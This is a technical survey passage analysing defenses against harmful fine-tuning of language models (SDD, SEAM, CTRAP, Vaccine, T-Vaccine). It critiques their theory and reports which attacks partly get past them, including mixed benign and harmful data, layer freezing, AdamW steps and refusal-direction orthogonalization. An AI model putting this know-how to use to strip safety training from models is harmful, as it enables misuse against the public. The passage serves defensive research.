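Chen and colleagues later write that they have shown a condition for "a severe decline in general capability", but the theorem proves only that one number is lower than another. With three classes, both scores in the first row correspond to accuracies above 99.9999%, and the small noise terms that the formulas leave out could be larger than the difference between the two. The last row shows that a severe decline is possible in this theoretical model, but getting one took a harmful model with no reliable features and 396 features that carry no information outside the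 training data.

A harmful model made by fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from the original's parameters and would probably keep most of its features. Suppose the two models in the second row share 9 invariant and 10 spurious features. The mixture's score is then 4.5, just below the original's 4.7, and both accuracies are still above 99.9999%, so an attacker would not notice the difference.

### Attacks that change the model only a little

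Theorem 2's upper bound on accuracy can also fail when $\lambda$ is close to 1. Lin and colleagues derived the formula for $s_{\text{mix}}$ for an equal mixture, $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Chen and colleagues use it as an upper bound for every $\lambda$, arguing that no other mixture can be more accurate. But as $\lambda$ approaches 1, the attacked model becomes the original model, which is more accurate than the bound whenever $s_{\text{mix}}<s_{\text{orig}}$.

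In the last row of the table, with $\lambda=0.9$, the bound puts accuracy at 46% or less, but accuracy stays close to 100%. The share $\lambda$ applies to both the selector and the classifier, so each of the original's features has weight $0.9^2=0.81$ and each of the harmful model's has weight $0.1^2=0.01$. Even if all four of the original's spurious features point to the same wrong class, its five invariant features keep the right class ahead by 0.81. The harmful model's 396 features typically change that lead by only about 0.16.

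The mistake is in how the appendix handles the weights. There, $\lambda$ affects only the features that both models share, so it drops out when they share none. Lin and colleagues had already given a counterexample, in which they mixed two models with no features in common and found that accuracy fell by more than $34p^3/729$ once one model had over $\sqrt5$ times the weight of the other. The appendix also assumes that shared spurious features never favor the right class, which contradicts the definition of a spurious feature whenever $p<1$.

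This gap covers attacks that matter in practice. If the mixture models fine-tuning reasonably well, a $\lambda$ near 1 corresponds to a short attack. Harmful fine-tuning can remove most refusals within a few steps, so an attacker may have no reason to continue.

Even with a corrected bound, the theorem would not fully support the claim about SDD, because it isn't specific to SDD. It applies to any original model with the right counts, and SDD barely changes a chat model's general ability before an attack. If the theorem predicted a large fall in ability for the SDD version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, it would presumably predict one for the ordinary version too. Yet Yang and colleagues' attack barely reduced the ability of a larger version of that model. The theorem also compares one model before and after an attack rather than a defended model with an undefended one.

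### Displacing the good answer

The second argument does involve SDD's training data. Let $x$ be a harmful question, $y_c$ the attacker's harmful answer and $y_o$ the answer that the released model would give. For the cyberbullying question used earlier, $y_o$ would be something like the biography of J.K. Rowling. Chen and colleagues describe the attacker as maximizing the probability that $y_c$ beats $y_o$. They calculate this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning two scores into a probability of preference:

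$$p(y_c\succ y_o\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,y_o)-r(x,y_c)}}.$$

For the score they use $r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_*(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_*$ is the optimal policy, the model that the attacker is aiming for. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$\max_\theta\;\frac{\pi_*(y_c\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_*(y_c\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\pi_*(y_o\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)}.$$

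The SDD paper concludes that $\pi_*(y_o\mid x)$ will decrease during the attack. Since SDD has made $y_o$ a high-quality answer, the paper predicts that this decrease will damage the model's general ability.

The conclusion does not follow from the formula. Training changes $\theta$ but not the optimal policy, which is a fixed target, so $\pi_*(y_o\mid x)$ cannot decrease. Only $\pi_\theta$ can change, and to make the expression larger, the attacker would have to lower $\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$ relative to $\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$, making the harmful answer less likely compared with the good one. Suppose the target gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8 and the good answer 0.1, while the released model gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The expression starts at about 0.98 and falls to 0.5 if the attack succeeds completely and the model matches the target.

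The formula resembles one in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method (DPO) for training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reward there is

$$r^*(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\beta$ is a constant and $Z(x)$ cancels when the formula compares two answers to the same question. As *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out, DPO then replaces the unknown optimal policy in the numerator with the model in training. Raising the preferred answer's probability therefore raises its reward. Chen and colleagues keep the optimal policy in the numerator and put the model in training in the denominator, which reverses the effect.

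The argument's intuition is sound for questions in the attacker's dataset, and it does not need a theory of preferences. Making the harmful answer's first token more likely makes all other tokens less likely in total, just as SDD's own training made refusals less likely. Cross-entropy loss also lowers each competing token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely competing token is pushed down the most. After a successful attack, the model should therefore rarely answer the cyberbullying question with the Rowling biography.

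### From harmful questions to ordinary ones

SDD's claim also requires the model to get worse at writing the biography when someone asks for one. $\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$, the probability of a good answer to a harmful question, can fall to almost nothing without any change in the probability of the same text after an ordinary request. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction in its analysis of training that lowers an answer's probability. It treats the effect on other predictions separately, and that effect depends partly on how confident the model already was in them.

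Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing needless refusals, uses this kind of analysis for the first token of an answer. For one small training step on question $x$ with answer $y$, the change in the model's log-probabilities for a different question $x'$ is approximately

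$$\Delta\log\pi^t(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal A^t(x')\,\mathcal K^t(x',x)\,\mathcal G^t(x,y).$$

$\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mathcal G^t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores for $x$. The kernel $\mathcal K^t$ measures how much changing the parameters to alter the scores for $x$ also alters the scores for $x'$. $\mathcal A^t$ converts score changes into changes in log-probability. If the kernel is close to zero, a step on the harmful question has almost no effect on the other question. If the kernel is large, the effect could be in either direction.

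For SDD to work as claimed, the kernel between harmful and ordinary questions has to be large, and the attack has to make good answers to both less likely. Chen and colleagues assume this when they infer from lower probabilities on harmful questions that the model will respond irrationally to any instruction. Zloczower and colleagues are more cautious and write that the attack "is intended to damage general instruction following". SDD's loss covers only harmful questions paired with unrelated answers, so it has no term that enforces a link between harmful and ordinary questions. SEAM, a related defense, explicitly trains for such a link.

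There are two reasons to doubt that the damage spreads by itself. First, SDD's own training changes how the model answers harmful questions while leaving its exam scores almost the same, so the model can evidently treat harmful questions and exam questions differently. SDD uses a very low learning rate, and an attack could be less selective, but the defense works only if the two kinds of question are separate when the developer trains the model and linked when the attacker does. Second, an ordinary chat model originally answers a harmful question with a fluent refusal, and harmful fine-tuning displaces that refusal with little loss of general ability. Suppressing a biography may do more harm than suppressing a refusal because a biography draws on more of the model's general abilities, which is plausible but needs evidence.

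The most direct test would track the probability of a single answer during an attack. Researchers could measure the probability of the Rowling biography after the cyberbullying question and after an ordinary request for a biography, in both the SDD model and an undefended control. If the damage spreads as claimed, the probability after the ordinary request should fall much further in the SDD model. Estimates of the kernel would help explain the result, particularly if SDD made it larger between harmful and ordinary questions. Testing a version of SDD with random text in place of good answers would also help. If that version lost just as much ability under attack, the quality of the displaced answers would not matter.

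Harmless retraining would also be a useful test. The displacement argument depends only on $y_c$ replacing a good answer, not on $y_c$ being harmful, so it implies that a developer who later trains an SDD model to refuse harmful questions would ruin the model too. If the model kept its abilities through that training but lost them under attack, displacement could not be the whole explanation, and something about the harmful answers themselves would have to be causing the damage.

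## How SEAM and CTRAP tie harmful learning to loss of ability

SEAM and CTRAP are self-destruction defenses that use the training objective to link harmful learning to loss of ability. In SDD, Chen and colleagues rely on the training data alone. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, designed SEAM so that learning harmful answers and keeping general ability require opposite changes to the model's parameters. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, simulate one step of an attack during training and teach the resulting model to repeat a meaningless word. Both methods develop the idea of a self-destructing model, which Peter Henderson and colleagues introduced in 2023.

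### SEAM's three losses

SEAM needs 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers from BeaverTails, the same questions with refusals written by GPT-4o, and 4,000 ordinary instructions with answers from Alpaca. The defender therefore needs a real harmful answer to the cyberbullying question used earlier, which SDD does not require.

At each training step, the program computes two gradients at the model's current parameters. One, $g_h$, is the gradient of harmful loss, and an attacker moves the parameters against it. The other, $g_c$, is the gradient of the loss on Alpaca, which stands in for capability loss. SEAM's self-destruction loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

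$$\mathcal L_{sd}(\theta)=\rho=\frac{g_h\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. Lowering it toward $-1$ means that a training step that makes harmful answers more likely also makes the model's ordinary answers worse.

A short attack might not take enough of these steps to ruin the model. SEAM therefore also raises harmful loss before release, using the unlearning loss $\mathcal L_{ul}=-\mathcal L_h$. The attacker then needs more steps to lower the harmful loss, and these do more damage to the model. SEAM applies a logarithm to this term to keep it from wiping out the model's other abilities.

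The remaining term, $\mathcal L_{up}$, is the ordinary training loss on GPT-4o's refusals. Wang and colleagues call it the utility preservation loss, although it contains no ordinary instructions. SEAM uses Alpaca only to compute a gradient and never trains the model on its answers. They found that training on refusals preserved ability better than training on ordinary answers, and suggest that refusals keep the model's internal handling of harmful questions stable while the unlearning term pushes the model away from harmful answers. Without this term, the model's test scores were close to random guessing even before any attack.

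The full objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{ul}+\alpha\mathcal L_{up}+\beta\mathcal L_{sd},$$

with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.01$. Training lasts 500 steps with eight examples in each.

### Computing the self-destruction term

Lowering the cosine requires calculating how both gradients would change if the parameters changed. Each loss's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, describes this. For a model with seven billion parameters, a Hessian has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to compute.

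SEAM only needs the product of each Hessian with one particular vector, however. Let $\bar g_h$ and $\bar g_c$ be the gradients scaled to length 1, and $H_h$ and $H_c$ the two Hessians. As Wang and colleagues derive in their appendix,

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{sd}=\frac{H_h\delta_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}+\frac{H_c\delta_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert},\qquad \delta_h=\bar g_c-\rho\bar g_h,\quad \delta_c=\bar g_h-\rho\bar g_c.$$

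A Hessian times a vector is the rate at which the gradient changes along that vector. The program can estimate it by moving the parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ and computing the gradient again:

$$H_h\delta_h\approx\frac{g_h(\theta+\epsilon\delta_h)-g_h(\theta)}{\epsilon},$$

and likewise for $H_c\delta_c$. Four gradients thus replace two enormous matrices. (The pseudocode in the paper swaps the two directions of movement, but the derivation supports the version given here.)

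The error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{K_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}+\frac{K_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert}\right)+O(\epsilon^2),$$

where $K_h$ and $K_c$ measure how quickly each Hessian changes near the current parameters. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a tighter bound, but if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the gradients. In practice $10^{-3}$ worked, while $10^{-6}$ and anything from $10^{-2}$ up either hurt the released model or weakened the self-destruction. SEAM takes about three times as long to train with the cosine term as without it.

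This bound is SEAM's only theorem. It shows that the program can lower the cosine roughly as intended, but not what happens when someone attacks the finished model.

### What a harmful step does near the released weights

A first-order expansion shows why opposed gradients should make an attack destructive. If the attacker takes one plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on harmful data, capability loss becomes

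$$\mathcal L_c(\theta-\eta g_h)\approx\mathcal L_c(\theta)-\eta\,g_c\cdot g_h=\mathcal L_c(\theta)-\eta\rho\,\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_h\rVert.$$

When $\rho$ is negative, the last term adds to the capability loss. For example, with gradients of length 1 and $\rho=-0.5$, a step that lowers harmful loss by 0.01 raises capability loss by 0.005.

The approximation leaves out terms that grow with $\eta^2$, so it guarantees a rise only for a small enough step. The attacker then computes gradients at the new parameters, where SEAM never set the cosine. The cosine will stay negative for some distance, since gradients change continuously, but Wang and colleagues do not prove how far. An attack of several hundred steps may move the parameters well beyond that distance, and experiments are needed to show whether it still damages the model's abilities there.

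Even close to the released weights, the guarantee applies only to plain gradient descent. Most of the attacks in SEAM's tests use AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales each parameter's step separately. Its first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, regardless of gradient size. For example, if a model has three parameters, with $g_h=(3,-1,-1)$ and $g_c=(-1,-1,-1)$, the dot product is $-1$, so a plain harmful step raises capability loss. If each parameter instead moves by the same amount, the product becomes $(1,-1,-1)\cdot(-1,-1,-1)=1$, and capability loss falls.

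Opposed gradients also leave the attacker other directions to move in. Consider the direction $d=-(\bar g_h+\bar g_c)$. Its product with each scaled gradient is

$$\bar g_h\cdot d=\bar g_c\cdot d=-(1+\rho),$$

which is negative unless $\rho=-1$. A small step along $d$ therefore lowers both losses. Geometrically, $d$ bisects the angle between the two downhill directions, and as long as that angle is less than 180 degrees, the bisector slopes down for both. Only when the gradients are exactly opposed does the sum vanish, so that every direction that lowers one loss raises the other.

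Moving along $d$ slows the attacker down, because each loss falls only $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times as fast as it would along its own steepest path. This is half as fast for $\rho=-0.5$ and 22% as fast for $\rho=-0.9$. Exact opposition ($\rho=-1$) seems unlikely for a model with billions of parameters, particularly since the attacker's data will differ from the defender's.

It is hard to tell how close SEAM comes to making the gradients for harmful and ordinary data point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues plot gradients for 100 batches of each and report angles of more than 90 degrees between the two kinds. But the plots show only two dimensions and leave out the one along which the gradients vary most, so the full gradients could be more or less opposed than they appear in the plots.

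### CTRAP's simulated attack

Yi and colleagues arrived at the idea of self-destruction after testing two defenses that try to erase harmful knowledge. Both resisted the early steps of an attack on Llama-2-7B with 500 harmful examples, but after about 400 steps the defended models learned harmful answers as effectively as an undefended model. They attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, and conclude that a defense should make the attacker lose that ability.

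CTRAP, short for Collapse Trap, defines the intended ruin exactly. A collapsed model predicts one fixed token $e$, such as "error", whatever text comes before it. For a prompt $x$ and an ordinary answer $y$ from a dataset of general dialogue, the collapse loss is the average of

$$-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log p_\theta(e\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

It is low when the model gives "error" a high probability at every position.

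Training then goes through the following steps:

1. The program computes the gradient $g_h$ on a batch of harmful questions and answers.
2. It simulates one step of an attack, which gives the hypothetical parameters $\theta'=\theta-s\,g_h$, where $s$ is the step size.
3. It measures the collapse loss of $\theta'$ on general dialogue.
4. It updates the real parameters $\theta$ to lower both the ordinary safety-training loss and, with a weight of 0.1, the collapse loss of $\theta'$.

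The safety-training data consists of 5,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers and 5,000 ordinary conversations. The simulated attack uses another 5,000 harmful question-answer pairs. The released model has to answer the ordinary conversations well, while the simulated attacked model has to answer them with "error". This setup makes training 2.8 times slower.

The same kind of expansion shows how CTRAP resembles SEAM. Writing $\ell_{col}$ for the collapse loss,

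$$\ell_{col}(\theta-s\,g_h)\approx\ell_{col}(\theta)-s\,g_h\cdot\nabla\ell_{col}(\theta).$$

This would be small if the model were already close to collapse, but training on good answers prevents that. It can therefore only be small if the harmful gradient points the same way as the collapse gradient, so that learning harmful answers also teaches the model to repeat "error". SEAM makes harmful learning raise the loss on good answers, while CTRAP makes it lower the loss on one particular bad answer.

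CTRAP simulates one step of an attack, and SEAM shapes the gradients at the released weights, but neither trains the model on what happens hundreds of steps later. CTRAP is also sensitive to the size of its simulated step, $s$. After an attack with 100 harmful examples, 2.2% of answers were harmful with $s=0.1$, compared with 8.4% with $s=0.05$ and 10.8% with $s=0.5$. Yi and colleagues think that a step of the wrong size fails to imitate a real attack.

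SDD's recipe is simpler, but it gives the developer no quantity to monitor during training that would show whether harmful learning has become linked to loss of ability. SEAM's cosine and CTRAP's collapse loss provide at least some evidence of such a link near the released weights.

### SEAM before and after an attack

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They measured ability as the average score on MMLU and three other multiple-choice tests, which cover truthfulness, science and common sense. SEAM lowered this average only from 51.6% to 50.8%. The drop was larger for some newer models, such as the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which fell from 61.5% to 55.2%.

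Harmless fine-tuning still worked. After training on four ordinary tasks, the SEAM model was within 1.5 points of the undefended model on three and 3.3 points ahead on the fourth. It also did about as well after training on exam questions in mathematics, medicine and law.

The main attack fine-tuned the model for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. Wang and colleagues varied its strength by changing the learning rate and ran each version 20 times with different random seeds. A classifier trained on BeaverTails scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. In a separate test of generalization, they trained SEAM on seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. Each entry below gives harmfulness first, then ability.

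| Learning rate | Undefended | SEAM | SEAM, unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3 / 51.7 | 2.6 / 47.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5 / 50.6 | 3.1 / 42.7 | 1.5 / 47.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4 / 49.7 | 5.5 / 39.3 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 78.8 / 49.8 | 0.2 / 25.8 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5 / 50.2 | 0.0 / 26.6 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

Unlike SDD's results, these include an undefended model as a control. The SEAM model's score fell below 30%, roughly what guessing would give, at the two highest learning rates. SEAM caused this collapse, since the undefended model kept almost all its ability at every learning rate.

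The cosine term in particular seems to cause the loss of ability. Attacks hardly affected ability when Wang and colleagues left the term out. When they kept it but cut its weight from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack at $1\times10^{-4}$ produced the kind of model an attacker wants, one that is harmful but still capable, with a harmfulness score of 67.5 and an ability of 47.3%.

A model protected by SEAM keeps refusing under weaker attacks, as it would with an anchoring defense, and stops producing coherent text under stronger ones. After the attack at $5\times10^{-5}$, the printed sample answers are fluent refusals. After the attack at $1\times10^{-4}$, they are strings of "the", "to" and punctuation. Wang and colleagues present this as a dilemma for the attacker, who can have a capable model or a compliant one. SEAM fails if an attack of intermediate strength leaves the model both capable and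 compliant.

The paper counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its ability is above 30% after an attack. None of the 11 attacks in the main comparison, which varied the amount of data, the training algorithm and the learning rate and included LoRA, met this definition. But three other attacks did. The weakest attack with unseen categories left the defended model at 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% ability, compared with 27.1% harmfulness for the undefended model. In tests on other models, one attack left the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 17.5% harmfulness and 40.4% ability, and another left the eight-billion version at 12.6% and 35.5%. Without the defense, harmfulness after those two attacks was far higher, at 77.4% and 78.0%. Still, the three results don't fit the claim that the attacker always faces a dilemma.

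Wang and colleagues also checked whether an honest user might set off the collapse, by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 harmless requests that sound sensitive. The model's ability rose slightly, and it still refused 98% of unsafe requests. But this test used LoRA, and even 10,000 harmful examples with LoRA left the SEAM model's ability at about 48%. Full fine-tuning on the same requests would be a harder test.

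### Attacks adapted to SEAM

As with SDD, an obvious way for an attacker to adapt is to train on ordinary data as well. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on Alpaca with BeaverTails examples mixed in, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. Each entry again gives harmfulness and then ability.

| Share of harmful data | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 / 51.2 | 4.0 / 51.5 |
| 1% | 12.6 / 51.2 | 5.5 / 51.2 |
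| 5% | 27.5 / 53.2 | 5.5 / 52.6 |
| 10% | 50.9 / 51.9 | 9.1 / 50.7 |
| 20% | 76.6 / 51.5 | 9.5 / 50.8 |

With 20% harmful data, SEAM's harmfulness score was 9.5%, just under the 10% threshold. In the main experiment, SEAM's scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 1.2 points, so a different seed could have put the score above the threshold.

Wang and colleagues describe the outcome as "graceful utility degradation", but ability stayed near 51%, and the attack did not trigger self-destruction. The model stayed safe because it resisted learning harmful answers. That resistance is considerable, given the undefended model's harmfulness score of 76.6%, but it comes from anchoring, so an attacker who overcame it would have a fully capable model. Purely harmful data at the same learning rate gave a harmfulness score of 3.1% and an ability of 42.7%, so mixing in ordinary data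 raised both numbers, to the attacker's benefit. Nobody tested harmful shares between 20% and 100%.

The paper's appendices contain several more attacks. The table shows the most harmful result that each achieved against SEAM.

| Attack | Harmfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Purely harmful data, plus a term in the loss for ordinary tasks | 9.4 | 44.6 |
| Random noise added to the gradients | 5.7 | 42.9 |
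| A term in the loss that tries to undo the opposition between gradients | 8.2 | 35.5 |
| Middle layers frozen during training | 6.7 | 42.5 |
| LoRA on more of the model's weight matrices | 8.6 | 45.3 |
| Very low learning rate, many more steps | 9.9 | 39.2 |

Every result is under 10%, but some of these tests were not very demanding. The attack that added a term for ordinary tasks gave it a weight of at most 0.2, so harmful loss counted at least five times as much. If the two gradients had equal length and a cosine of $-0.9$, a weight of 0.2 would cancel less than a quarter of the first-order damage. The harmfulness scores for the four weights are also almost identical to those for the four mixtures above. The first three are 5.5, 5.5 and 9.1 in both attacks, and the fourth is 9.4 in one and 9.5 in the other. Such a close match is odd for two different attacks and may be a reporting error.

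Freezing the middle layers, which often matter most for harmful fine-tuning, weakened the self-destruction. At a learning rate of $1\times10^{-4}$, ability fell to 37.3% instead of 25.8%, while harmfulness stayed low. Wang and colleagues suggest that training the other layers is a poor way to make a model harmful. Attacking an undefended model the same way would test this, but the ten figures they print for that test are identical to those from the ordinary attack, so they probably didn't run it.

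The result at a very low learning rate was measured after 12,500 steps. By 50,000 steps at the same rate, the model had collapsed, with ability at 25.7%. Nothing was measured in between, so an attacker who stopped training partway might have found a point where harmfulness had passed 10% and ability had not yet fallen below 30%.

One attack, orthogonalization, succeeded without any harmful fine-tuning. It identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and edits the weights to remove it. This worked on 99% of requests for the undefended model and 98% for SEAM. Further training on 500 more varied refusals lowered the rate to 36%. The attack doesn't refute SEAM's claim, which covers only harmful fine-tuning, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit it this way.

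Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, whereas the attack that ruined it had used 1,000 examples. The model's ability never rose above 25.8%, whether the repair data was ordinary, harmful or mixed. The damage therefore seems to last, at least under ordinary fine-tuning. However, an attacker who kept a copy of the released model could start again from it with a milder attack.

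### CTRAP's results

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for fine-tuning services. They attacked three models by fine-tuning them with LoRA on 100 to 500 harmful examples, for 20 passes over the data. A moderation model then judged whether the answers to 1,000 test questions were harmful. The control for each model was the same model with ordinary safety training.

After fine-tuning with 500 harmful examples, Google's Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time in the control and 11.3% with CTRAP. Across all five attack sizes, CTRAP reduced the average rate from 39.4% to 5.2% on Gemma, from 22.4% to 1.5% on Qwen2-7B and from 34.2% to 10.4% on Llama-2-7B. CTRAP barely affected harmless fine-tuning, with accuracy on sentiment, news-topic and mathematics tasks, averaged over the three models, within a percentage point of the control's.

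These figures measure harmfulness, so they don't show that the models lost their general ability. A sample answer is more direct evidence. The attacked model begins with "There are no" and then repeats "error" until it runs out of space. Yi and colleagues also tracked the collapse loss on general dialogue during an attack. By definition, this loss should fall as the model collapses, but they describe it as rising sharply under a purely harmful attack. That is hard to reconcile with the definition or the sample answer, so this measurement doesn't settle whether the model collapsed.

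When Yi and colleagues mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, CTRAP's harmful loss fell more slowly than in a purely harmful attack, and its collapse loss changed more slowly too. With 25% harmful data, the CTRAP-protected Gemma model gave harmful answers 3.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the control. As with SEAM, a low rate could mean that the model had hardly begun to learn harmful answers, not that it had collapsed. Telling these apart would require measuring the model's ability after the mixed attack and continuing training until it had learned the harmful data. Zloczower and colleagues later retested CTRAP with longer attacks.

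## How defenses try to keep refusals stable when weights or activations change

Anchoring defenses, unlike SEAM and CTRAP, try to keep harmful loss high. One large family prepares the model for the changes that fine-tuning will make. During safety training, these defenses search for the small change that would most damage the model's refusals, then train the model to refuse despite it. If the search works, other changes of the same size should do less damage.

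### What a bounded guarantee covers

Zloczower and colleagues write the family's shared objective as a minimization over the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\;\big[R(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_c(\theta)\big],\qquad R(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta).$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary safety-training loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers other requests well. $\delta$ is a change to the model, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the defender prepares for, usually all changes of length at most $\rho$. $R$ is the loss after the most damaging change in $\Delta$, and the minimization adjusts the parameters to keep $R$ low. $\lambda\,\mathcal L_c$ protects the model's general ability.

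A defense that keeps refusals probable also keeps the loss on harmful answers high, at least at the start of the answer, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of at least 0.9 after every change in $\Delta$, a different token that opens a harmful answer has a probability of at most 0.1, so its loss is at least $-\log 0.1\approx2.3$.

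This protection ends at the edge of $\Delta$. A made-up example shows what that means. Suppose harmful loss depends only on the distance $d$ that an attacker has moved the parameters, and the defender has prepared for changes up to $\rho=1$:

$$\mathcal L_h(d)=\begin{cases}3-0.01d & 0\le d\le1\\ 3.99-d & 1<d\le3\\ 0.99 & d>3.\end{cases}$$

The loss is almost flat within the radius and falls steeply beyond it. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, each step moves the parameters by an amount equal to the slope, which is 0.01 inside the radius and 1 just outside it.

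| Steps | Distance moved | Harmful loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.995 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.99 |
| 101 | 1.01 | 2.98 |
| 102 | 2.01 | 1.98 |
| 103 | 3.01 | 0.99 |

Someone who stopped the test after 100 steps would conclude that the attack had failed. Three more steps complete it.

The radius is a distance, so the number of steps needed to cross it depends on the optimizer and learning rate. An attacker with ten times the learning rate reaches the edge in 10 steps instead of 100. AdamW takes steps of similar size on gentle and steep slopes, so the flatness would hardly slow it down, and it would reach the edge in 20 steps of 0.05. In all these cases, harmful loss is still at least 2.99 everywhere within a distance of 1, but the defender can't tell from this how soon an attacker will leave that region or what happens afterwards.

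Real defenses offer less than the example does. They estimate the worst change from a single gradient. This estimate is accurate only for small changes, and the defenses compute it only on the defender's own training examples.

### Changes to activations: Vaccine and T-Vaccine

Vaccine (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) is an early defense of this kind, designed for fine-tuning services. Huang, Hu and Liu compared a model's activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next, before and after fine-tuning on partly harmful data. When the data contained more harmful examples, the activations on prompts from the safety training moved further, and the model gave more harmful answers. They call this movement harmful embedding drift and consider it the probable cause of the lost refusals, which the two trends support but don't prove.

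In Vaccine, the change $\delta$ is therefore a disturbance to the activations. The program adds a vector $\epsilon_l$ to the output $e_l$ of each layer $l$, and $\rho$ limits the combined length of these vectors across all layers. Treating the loss as a straight line near the current activations gives the worst choice:

$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal L}{\lVert(\nabla_{e_1}\mathcal L,\dots,\nabla_{e_L}\mathcal L)\rVert}.$$

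Vaccine gives a larger share of the disturbance to layers where a small change does more harm to the refusals. Each training step runs the model twice, once to find the disturbance and once to train with it in place, so training takes about twice as long. Aiming the disturbance is worth the extra time. Random noise strong enough to bring harmful answers down to 53.6% also cut accuracy on the customer's task to 69.6%, while Vaccine with $\rho=5$ brought harmful answers down to 46.2% and kept accuracy at 92.8%.

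The main test simulated a customer fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, some of them replaced by harmful ones. A moderation model then judged the answers to 500 new harmful questions. When 5% of the data was harmful, the model trained with Vaccine gave harmful answers 42.8% of the time, compared with 52.6% after ordinary safety training. At 20% harmful data, the gap was smaller, with rates of 56.6% and 60.0%. Huang, Hu and Liu argued that a provider would easily notice such a large share of harmful data. In 2024 they presented Vaccine as the first defense against harmful fine-tuning.

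However, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers 42.4% of the time even when the customer's data contained nothing harmful. It was never close to safe in this experiment and met only the weaker standard of being less harmful than an undefended model.

Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the rate of harmful answers from 54.4% to 44.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on the customer's task from 94.4% to 89.0%. The defender therefore chooses $\rho$ by weighing protection against accuracy. The method does not prevent a later attack from moving the activations further than $\rho$.

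Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Targeted Vaccine* that the method worked better when they disturbed only some of the layers. When they disturbed about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the attacked model gave harmful answers 14.6% of the time, compared with 23.8% when they disturbed all 32. The last ten layers also had the smallest gradients on harmful answers, which suggested that layers could be chosen by gradient size instead of by trying every combination.

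Their version, T-Vaccine, computes the length $s_l$ of the harmful loss's gradient with respect to each layer's output. It then picks layer $l$ with probability

$$p_l=\frac{s_l}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

At each step, T-Vaccine draws eight layers, then disturbs and trains only those. From time to time it recalculates each layer's probability of being drawn, for which the defender needs some harmful answers (200 in the experiments). Like Vaccine, it is claimed to preserve refusals when activations drift by a limited amount, but it concentrates on the layers that seem to matter most for safety. This table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on the sentiment task with different shares of harmful data.

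| Safety training | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 14.4 | 30.9 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| Vaccine | 1.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| T-Vaccine | 0.8 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 30.3 | 48.3 |

All three models start out much safer than those in the original Vaccine experiment, possibly because Liu and colleagues used an enriched set of safety examples. T-Vaccine halves the damage when 10% of the fine-tuning data is harmful, but at 40%, nearly half of the T-Vaccine model's answers are harmful.

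Choosing layers by their gradients gave 15.0% at 10% harmful data, about the same as simply disturbing the first 20 layers. The selection therefore seems to save effort more than it adds protection. It also saves memory, because the program stores less for the layers it doesn't disturb. Training used 23.5 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card, compared with 34.3 for Vaccine.

### Changes to weights: VAA, flat unlearning and LoX

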